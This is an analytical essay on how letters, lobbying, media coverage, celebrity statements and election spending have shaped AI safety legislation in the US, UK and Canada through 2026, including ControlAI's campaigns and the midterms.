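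Public support does not automatically produce letters either. In 2023, Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from people who said they would vote with the climate in mind. Its campaign produced 10,315 emails to candidates, fewer than one email for every 20 pledges.

### Two experiments with real votes

In a study published in 2009, Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher at Michigan State University, tested whether messages changed New Hampshire legislators' votes. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces used software to direct its supporters' emails to only one group. An average of about three emails per legislator raised support in two important votes by 20 percentage points.

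Three emails may have been enough because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. An average congressional district has about 760,000, so matching that rate would take about 760 emails per House member, well above the 92 that ControlAI plans.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, repeated the experiment with phone calls to Michigan's 148 state legislators. The calls concerned a bill requiring every school district to have a policy against bullying. A consulting firm called voters, told them about Matt Epling, a boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

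Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Those assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support it than those assigned 22. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between those two groups, but Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely on most issues that a few calls may be enough to influence them.

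The calls resembled those an AI campaign asks for. The callers were real constituents, but most would not have rung that day if an organisation hadn't told them a moving story and made calling easy. So legislators may respond to constituents' messages even when a campaign prompted them. However, the callers spoke to the office themselves, which takes more nerve than sending a prefilled email.

Several things make these results hard to apply to AI:

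- Each study covered one policy campaign, and neither 120 nor 148 legislators is enough to measure the size of an effect precisely.
- The anti-bullying bill received little press coverage, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on more prominent and divisive issues.
- The bill had some opponents, including a conservative Christian group and Republicans who thought it would promote gay rights. But they had nothing like the money of the AI industry's super PACs.
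- Both bills reached a vote. Utah's AI bill had the unanimous support of a House committee and still died in the Senate.

What supporters ask for matters too. The New Hampshire and Michigan messages asked legislators to vote for a particular bill. When *Writing Your Representatives* reviewed AI contact tools, ControlAI's form letter and the letter on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book expressed concern about extinction without naming any legislation. A legislator can agree with such a letter and do nothing. Asking a legislator to vote for or cosponsor a bill gives them a specific action to take, and the campaign can check whether they took it.

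Another experiment suggests that messages might work by informing legislators of local opinion. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008, according to an abstract reprinted by Washington Monthly. Legislators who saw the results for their own districts voted more in line with local opinion, according to ModernAction's summary. Among those who did not see them, votes were unrelated to local opinion.

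Legislators may therefore use messages as evidence of what the district wants when they have nothing better. Messages can mislead them, because people who write may differ greatly from those who don't. A campaign whose position is popular could instead pay for a poll in an undecided legislator's district, which would give the legislator better information. Most Americans favour rules on AI, so AI safety groups would have good reason to try this. They would have less reason to poll on extinction, which ranks low among people's concerns.

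### Lobbyists compared with constituents

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments in two state legislatures and found no sign that lobbyists changed legislators' public positions. This matters to campaigns choosing between hiring lobbyists and sponsoring videos, because lobbyists would be the better choice if lobbying worked much better than constituents' messages.

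In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in a Southern state on randomly chosen bills. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but this made them no more likely to cosponsor the bills. When a member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators, their support rose by about four percentage points. Legislators seem to have trusted the information less when it came from an advocate.

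The other three experiments, in a Northern state, concerned funding for higher education. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, sent information to about 200 legislators or a random selection of them and asked for supportive tweets. In the last experiment, no legislator tweeted about the programme, whether or not the association had contacted them.

These results are weaker evidence against lobbying's influence than they seem. Most of the lobbying was by email, and it came after others had largely settled what the bills would say. A lobbyist who has known a committee chair for ten years may have more influence over what goes into a bill than over how many legislators cosponsor it. Camp and colleagues also tested only technical information, but lobbyists can offer other things, including campaign money and news of how donors will react to a vote.

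There is some direct evidence that constituents influence legislators more than interest groups do. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan, in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support its legislation, but calls from constituents had some effect. Smith (2015), a former Missouri state senator, found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* that contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy in Missouri, while messages from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. But his study was not an experiment, and people may write more letters about bills that already have a good chance of passing.

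### How many messages it takes to change a vote

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments to estimate how many messages would change the outcome of a vote. The estimate depends on how far each message shifts a legislator, how many legislators there are, and how often a small shift would have reversed the result.

In Michigan, for example, calling each of 148 legislators 22 times would take about 3,300 calls. If these raised support across the legislature by 12 points, each point would take about 270 calls. Few votes are close enough for one point to matter, so the number of messages per changed outcome is far higher. The post conservatively assumes smaller effects than the experiments found.

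| | Michigan legislature | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per changed outcome (median) | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
| 90% range | 6,200 to 130,000 | 810,000 to 17 million |
| Cost per changed outcome (median) | $440,000 | $58 million |
| 90% range | $31,000 to $3.8 million | $4 million to $500 million |

Most of the cost is the value of volunteers' time. The post assumes that the volunteers earn more than average and write their own letters. Form letters would take about a tenth of the time but probably have less effect. For California, where the legislature has passed AI safety rules that affect the largest developers, the median cost is $3.1 million.

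The model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, which have a small chance of changing a vote's outcome, so it doesn't mean that a campaign can get its law by sending 17,000 messages. By its figures, 19,000 messages to Congress would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome. One appeal to the two million supporters ControlAI hopes to have would have a chance of about 2%, if Congress was about to vote on what they wanted.

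The model assigns every message the same effect. The Michigan experiment casts doubt on this, since 65 calls had no more effect than 22. The 12-point effect averages about half a point per call over 22 calls, but less than a fifth of a point over 65. If the first few calls produced nearly all of the effect, neither average estimates the effect of one more call. This matters most in Congress, where every office already receives a lot of mail.

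The model extends its state estimate to Congress by scaling the number of messages up by population and then doubling it. The doubling is a guess, made because Congress attracts more attention. Members of Congress also face more pressure from party leaders and national donors than a New Hampshire legislator does, and no experiment has measured how much less they respond to letters as a result.

The model also leaves out messages from the other side. Build American AI advertises a list of more than 500,000 supporters. If 2% of them responded to an appeal, they would send 10,000 messages, nearly three times as many as ControlAI's current list would produce. A member who received both sets of messages might conclude that constituents disagree with each other and feel free to decide either way.

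Its author has only weak to moderate confidence in the conclusion, and thinks $58 million would probably be worth paying for a federal version of California's or New York's AI safety law. This is a judgement about the law's value, and someone who thinks such laws do harm could use the same model to decide how much to spend on stopping one. The model's most useful result for either side is that messages probably have much more effect in a state legislature than in Congress. An AI campaign with 10,000 willing writers in one state would do better to wait for a close vote there and have them write to state legislators than to have them all write to Congress.

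### News coverage as another route

Legislators also learn what people care about from the news and public discussion of it. News outlets normally choose stories based on current events, so it is hard to tell whether coverage starts a debate or follows one. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, solved this problem by persuading outlets to let a coin toss decide when they would publish.

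For each experiment, two to five outlets wrote articles on an agreed subject in one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major events on that subject. A coin toss determined the week in which the outlets published, usually on a Tuesday, and the other week served as a comparison. The researchers counted Twitter posts about the policy area in both weeks.

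King and colleagues report that the articles led to 13,166 additional posts over the week, about 63% of a normal day's discussion. The balance of opinion could also shift by several percentage points, according to the Harvard Gazette. Most of the outlets were small, and they included *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *The Progressive*, so their readers may have been unusually ready to post about politics.

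The effect did not last long. Page views of the articles fell by about 96% between the first day and the sixth. King and colleagues also measured posts, which are only loosely related to votes, and they chose quiet weeks when a new subject had less competition. Anand, King and colleagues later worked with a single major outlet and found less influence (*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, 2025). Several outlets covering a subject at once may have more influence than one prestigious outlet, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle that.

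An AI campaign could try the same thing with newsletters and podcasts. ControlAI says its work with journalists has led to 22 pieces in outlets including *Time* and *The Guardian*. If a campaign got a few smaller outlets to cover the subject in the same week, shortly before a hearing, legislators' staff might see more people discussing it while the member was preparing questions. The campaign could toss a coin to choose between two suitable weeks, to help it find out whether the coverage made any difference.

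### Fake and AI-written messages

Staff value a personal letter largely because somebody made the effort to write it. AI can now produce thousands of letters that each sound personal. Legisletter, a campaigning tool that has sent more than 250,000 letters, offers to use AI to personalise supporters' letters "at scale". It also offers to check that people are eligible before they write, but a real constituent may still sign a letter without putting any thought into it.

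There is a good argument for letting people use AI to write to legislators. *Using AI to streamline your political advocacy*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the sender still reviews each message and that AI lets people with little free time take part. Someone who struggles to write formal English has as much right to a legislator's attention as a lawyer does. An AI-assisted letter that expresses what the sender believes is no less genuine than a signed form letter.

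Still, the letter becomes weaker evidence of how much the sender cares. If most letters contain a story about someone's children, an office can no longer use such stories to identify the people who feel strongly. Even before this technology, supporters who edited a campaign's text often added little. *The Case Against Mass E-mails* examined the 1,000 longest edited emails that supporters of the campaign group MoveOn sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency about mercury pollution in 2004, and found that very few contained relevant new information.

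Legislators' offices may have trouble recognising AI-written mail. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators were only about two percentage points less likely to answer the AI's emails than the students'. They answered fewer than one in five emails of either kind, and the experiment does not show how many they read or took seriously.

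Faking public support doesn't require AI either. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them by using people's names without their consent. One college student on the other side had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

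After a fraud like that, an official has reason to discount all mass comments, including sincere ones. This does more harm to campaigns with real supporters. ControlAI would benefit less from 40,000 emails if offices assumed software had sent them, and so would an industry group with genuine members.

Phone calls and visits are harder to fake than written messages, although AI voices are making calls easier to fake. Staff already rank visits above every kind of letter. Only dozens of ControlAI's supporters have come to its trial events in person, compared with its 200,000 messages. But ten constituents who ask for a meeting at a local office and can answer questions about a bill may do more to convince a member that people care than another thousand prefilled emails.

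## What public campaigns achieved in AI policy fights

A campaign may try to block a measure, put a subject on lawmakers' agenda, or get a law passed. Blocking tends to be easiest because a bill has to get through committees, usually two chambers, and then past a governor or president, so its opponents can lose at several stages and still stop it. The three goals also differ in how easily a campaign's effect can be traced. When a measure fails, reporters can often identify who stopped it and ask what changed that person's mind. A campaign to put a subject on the agenda can easily count debates and hearings, but some would have taken place without it. By the time a law passes, it usually has so many supporters that nobody can tell how much each contributed.

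### California's SB 1047

In 2024, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener tried to make AI developers take precautions against catastrophes. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

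Both sides fought mostly with open letters, opinion articles and posts on X. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a letter supporting the bill, and Elon Musk endorsed it on X. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. More than 120 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures made the same request five days before he announced his decision. Among opponents, the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders, and the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng warned that the bill would harm open models, which anyone can download and modify.

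Some opponents told founders that they could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model. Wiener replied that the criminal penalty applied only to lying to the state under oath. He removed the penalty in August anyway, along with a proposed new regulatory body. Public criticism may have helped force these changes, but Anthropic and other companies were also lobbying him directly.

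The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May and the Assembly by about three to one in August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

SB 1047 had passed both chambers, but its opponents could still stop it by persuading Newsom to veto it. They had backing that no online campaign could supply. Eight California Democrats in Congress had urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had publicly opposed the bill. So had OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all employ many people in the state. Newsom could not run for governor again, so voters had less leverage over him. He had also signed two bills protecting performers from unauthorised digital copies less than two weeks before the Hollywood letter made the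 news, so he could reject the actors' request on SB 1047 without looking indifferent to their industry.

It was hard for either side to use public opinion against the other because each had its own polls. Surveys for a think tank that favours regulation found large majorities for the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's poll, which described fines on small start-ups and orders from state bureaucrats, found more people against the bill than for it.

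After the defeat, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on AI rules, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients. The 2024 campaign probably helped by making the subject familiar and showing legislators which provisions provoked the most resistance. But SB 53 dropped much of what companies had objected to, including the outside audits and the new liability for disasters.

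### The freeze on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Few people outside the technology industry had been paying attention to the freeze. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the freeze and would have voted no if she had.

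Opponents then had about six weeks to fight the freeze. Steve Bannon attacked it on his podcast, *War Room*, and so did Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who often appears there. Child-safety groups argued that it would protect companies whose chatbots harmed children. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. These officials had their own interest in opposing the freeze because it would have taken away their powers. Republican senators could not easily dismiss them as enemies of the party.

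The Senate was less united than the final vote of 99 to 1 suggests. Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Bannon's allies and the child-safety groups said the exemptions were too weak. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the freeze. Once the freeze was clearly going to lose, its Senate supporters had little reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

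Blackburn reversed her position within about a day of the public criticism, which suggests that the criticism mattered. But Bannon and the child-safety groups were pressing someone who already had several reasons to agree with them. Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, which the country music industry valued, and Blackburn was about to run for governor. She had also spent years promoting a federal bill on children's safety online. Her reversal is still the best example in this section of a media campaign helping to block a measure.

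The attempt to impose the freeze also created lasting opposition. Ynet, summarising an investigation by Politico, calls it the turning point after which technology policy experts, consumer advocates and wealthy AI engineers began to organise. By November 2025, the White House and its allies in Congress were trying again through the annual defence bill. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described religious conservatives and campaigners for families opposing President Trump's advisers. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks's influence. Republican leaders left preemption out of the defence bill.

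Trump then bypassed Congress with a December executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Connecticut still enacted a broad AI law five months later, so *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) goes too far in saying that the order had neutered the states' ability to regulate AI. But the order does show the limits of blocking legislation. Campaigners had persuaded 99 senators, and the order did not need the Senate's approval. The White House also stopped the Utah bill with a letter.

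### ControlAI's signatures in Britain

ControlAI started approaching British lawmakers in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster (split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza and a co-author published these figures in a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both are members of Torchbearer Community, a ControlAI ally, and much of their data came from ControlAI.

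About three staff members did most of the work. They contacted lawmakers, briefed those who agreed to a meeting and asked them to sign. About 48.5% of the briefed lawmakers who had not already supported the campaign signed. If that rate applies to all 160 or so meetings, briefings produced about 78 signatures, or roughly 60% of the total. Supporters' emails produced an estimated five to ten, or 8% at most. The other lawmakers signed without a full briefing, some by email and some in person before the meeting began.

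ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers back its campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages from the public. This is true of a few lawmakers, but the group, though better known to the public for its videos, relied mainly on lobbying lawmakers directly. The share of lawmakers who backed the campaign after a meeting may overstate how persuasive the meetings would be to others, because those who accept a meeting about extinction risk are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation.

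The statement is also milder than ControlAI's campaign for a ban. Its signatories say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems." Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking ministers to keep their own commitment, which is much easier than demanding a worldwide ban. Mentioning extinction in public still took some courage. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began, the US representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on the subject.

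### How that compares with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's 125 signatures with the results of eight other British campaigns that differed in size, method and subject. They concluded that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources. But the campaigns counted different things. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months through an online form. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counted members of parliamentary groups it had served for 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network asked MPs only to accept some broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group was made up of MPs who wrote letters to a newspaper.

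Counting only MPs makes it possible to compare ControlAI with the three closest cases:

| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per month | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 3 | Binding rules for the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 3 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7 | A referendum on the European Union |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 | A climate change law |

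On this measure ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The comparison also gives ControlAI's reach as 8.9% of parliamentarians, against the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. The 8.9% seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. Only 93 of them sit there, which is about 6.6% of its members.

ControlAI's defenders make a good argument that the other campaigns had a head start. Before the People's Pledge began in 2011, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and much of the press agreed. Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, whereas ControlAI had to explain its subject from the beginning. The comparison also included only well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes ControlAI's record look worse than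 it would against a random selection.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. The musician Thom Yorke helped launch it in May 2005, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months later. Ministers could see that many voters and organisations wanted one, and all the main parties were competing to look green. Like the Big Ask, the People's Pledge contributed to a major change and had public support before it started. ControlAI has collected names without a large public movement, but both campaigns that changed policy had one.

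ControlAI also has little access to the people who write government policy. The comparison found at least 530 documented meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI had chosen to focus on backbenchers. Even so, the companies were talking to the ministers who decide policy, while ControlAI was recruiting backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments.

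### Debates, a kill switch and what became of it

ControlAI credits its coalition with two debates in the House of Lords on superintelligence and extinction risk. Peers did raise the subject more than once. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a transcript of proceedings, includes a complaint that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 22nd January 2026* (2026), a peer mentions experts' warnings of extinction and asks when a law will come. The minister, Lord Leong, gives no date and says that existing regulators can apply general principles such as safety and fairness. The question did not change the government's position.

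The most concrete proposal came in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled amendment NC12 to a cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and it had 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed this only if an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure in an important network. It would also have made ministers report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Computer Weekly and other outlets called the amendment a "kill switch", which gave ControlAI press coverage that a signature on a statement would not have attracted.

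The Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June, when the government could easily reject unwanted changes. One amendment, on reducing dependence on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 evidently failed too, because peers were soon asking for the same power. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported their call for emergency powers in September. Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists among its supporters, proposed a kill switch in the Lords. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

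Then, on 19 October, the government proposed its own AI amendment. It would help officials find out how AI caused a cyber security incident and prevent another, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a new government clause from the same week would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

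ControlAI's supporters had spent seven months arguing for emergency AI powers in the cyber security bill. The government adopted inspection powers but left out the power to shut systems down. During those months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models could carry out cyberattacks without human instruction. With the bill already before Parliament, the government might well have responded to those disclosures without the campaign. Sobel's amendment may have shown ministers where new powers would fit, but no statement from a minister or official confirms this.

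### Burnham's statement

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and that countries should agree on this urgently. He promised to put the issue at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. For two years, ControlAI had been asking British politicians to talk about losing control of AI, so it may deserve some of the credit.

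The government's own account points to influences other than public campaigns. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham drew on conversations with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and with the heads of AI laboratories. He asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham disclosed the attackers had used AI tools.

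MPs had also asked the prime minister about AI's dangers in September, after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the risk of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's testers, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

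ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but probably under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Burnham's proposals also differ from ControlAI's. He asked for human oversight, openness about risks and independent checks, and his government had already rejected the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Politicians seldom thank pressure groups, so the lack of any mention of them in the official account does not prove they had no influence. The speech may have been less risky to give because scores of lawmakers had already accepted the argument. This possible indirect effect is the closest public link between the campaign and the speech.

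### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI used the same method in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. ControlAI says this led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Andrea Miotti and a colleague from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

Committees choose their own witnesses, so the witness list is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings. It suggests that at least some members took ControlAI's concerns seriously and accepted its guidance on whom to hear. Canadian lawmakers also had other reasons to study AI in 2025 and 2026, which ControlAI's account leaves out. The hearings put extinction risk on the agenda of a national parliament, but hearings do not necessarily lead to a proposed law. ControlAI again worked through private briefings,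 and there is little sign that Canadian voters had demanded action.

### Statements with famous names

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Glenn Beck, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry signed it, and more than 100,000 other people eventually joined them. A mass statement like this is partly a media event, because reporters who would ignore a policy paper will cover an unlikely pair of signatories.

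Some signatories then used the statement in their own political work. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), one of them cited it while urging the Labour government to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and have the AI Security Institute enforce the ban. The same month, ControlAI announced that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its own statement. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported this, naming a former defence secretary and a former environment minister, and included the science and technology department's reply that existing rules already covered AI.

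By late 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The statement probably helped, because it had spread that demand widely. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published a month before the statement, was also an influence and may have persuaded Greg Casar.

The 2026 declaration endorsed by Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders had a broader aim, and people could support it without agreeing about extinction. It helps campaigners mainly because a politician of either party can point to an ally on the list. The alliance was older than the declaration, as Bannon had already fought the freeze on state laws alongside Democrats and children's groups in June 2025. The industry's proposal for that freeze did much to create the agreement among the signatories. No lawmaker has publicly named either document as the reason for a vote.

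### The 2026 midterms

American voters elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, after the first national campaign in which rival groups spent heavily on AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

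Those win rates can't show which side was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. The spending totals are uncertain too. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker of federal filings that puts the industry's side at $27.9 million and the safety and populist groups at a combined $44.4 million. The tracker covers only independent spending on federal races, so the groups' own totals probably include other spending, such as on state contests.

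Individual races are more informative:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House primary, New York (June) | $8 million against Alex Bores, $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from industry-backed groups | Graham lost |
| House, Colorado | Public First supported Manny Rutinel | Rutinel won |
| House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee backing Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
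| Governor, Florida | Over $2 million for Byron Donalds from Leading the Future | Donalds won |

Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, so his defeat was the industry's clearest success. It is weaker evidence of what money can do, because his supporters outspent the other side by almost two to one. Weigel reported the previous November that Bores had been nowhere near the lead in a crowded primary until Leading the Future attacked him. The attack gave him publicity and an argument for his candidacy. It also led some of the industry's donors to pull back after he lost. Greg Brockman withheld his second donation, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the group reported no new donations in the third quarter.

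Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, which shows how large the national swing was. Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Industry money did not prevent Graham's loss, but the result does not mean that voters punished him for accepting it. Public First's winners may also have won because of the swing. Rutinel and Wiener had both written state AI laws, but both were Democrats, and several Republicans whom the group backed lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Gage counts 11 candidates whom populist groups targeted, all of whom lost, although any Republican they targeted was already fairly likely to lose in November. Jimmy Gomez, one of the 11, was harder to beat because he was a sitting Democrat in California. He lost to a challenger supported by the Guardrails Alliance, which had spent heavily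 against him.

The Florida result shows that the industry can help elect a candidate and still gain little on policy. Donalds took the industry's help and then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after winning. Because the group's advertisements seldom mentioned AI, the winners it had backed could not claim that voters had endorsed its policy.

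### Why AI decided few contests

Hashim, the editor of Transformer, judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale calls AI a newly prominent issue among many that shaped the result. Although 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, they could name as many major factors as they liked. AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey, according to *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze arguing that the technology industry really won. Almost 40% of voters in exit polls put the economy first.

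Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. If both candidates in a district promise to protect children from chatbots, the issue can matter a great deal to voters without giving either candidate an advantage.

The rival groups mostly stayed out of the races still open in November, so they had little chance of deciding the general election. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports, based on Sledge's analysis of federal records, that the two biggest networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future said that money goes further in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape their views on AI. Sledge thinks the industry pulled back after discovering how unpopular AI was.

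Data centres were the exception, with voters siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some merely required approval for new sites or changed zoning rules. Even so, these results are the clearest sign in the election of what people wanted. But people were voting about electricity, noise and land near their homes, and few of the measures concerned whether a developer should publish a safety plan.

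No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this cycle, according to Ynet's summary of Politico's reporting. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio made data centres part of campaigns that unseated Republicans. The safety groups did best when they, too, talked about jobs, children and data centres. That helps to elect allies, but it is unclear how many voters were endorsing the rules on advanced AI that these groups most want.

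The election may do more for such rules than any of the earlier campaigns. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing, since Democrats will have less need to compromise and members will be less afraid of the industry's money. WilmerHale thinks Congress is now unlikely to broadly preempt state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that leads on AI, opposes preemption, and 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to leave state laws alone.

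Passing an AI law remains much harder than stopping one. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 55 or 56, and Trump would have to sign the bill. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to avoid the 60-vote rule by putting their freeze in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. The rule now helps them, because safety groups need the votes of at least four Republican senators.

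## Disclosure rules for paid political content

In the United States, a nonprofit can pay a creator to make a video about AI policy, and neither has to tell viewers about the payment. This is true whether the nonprofit wants stricter AI laws or none at all. Two federal agencies regulate similar paid messages, but their rules don't cover this kind.

### Why the sponsor can stay hidden

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, requires creators to disclose when they are paid to endorse a commercial product. It makes an exception for political messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). The FTC would therefore require a creator to disclose being paid to recommend a chatbot, but not being paid to argue against regulating chatbots.

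The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires most political advertisements to state who paid for them. In 2006, it decided that bloggers who took money from campaigns did not have to tell their readers. It reasoned that campaigns would report the payments anyway, and that it would be unfair to ask more of bloggers than of others paid by campaigns.

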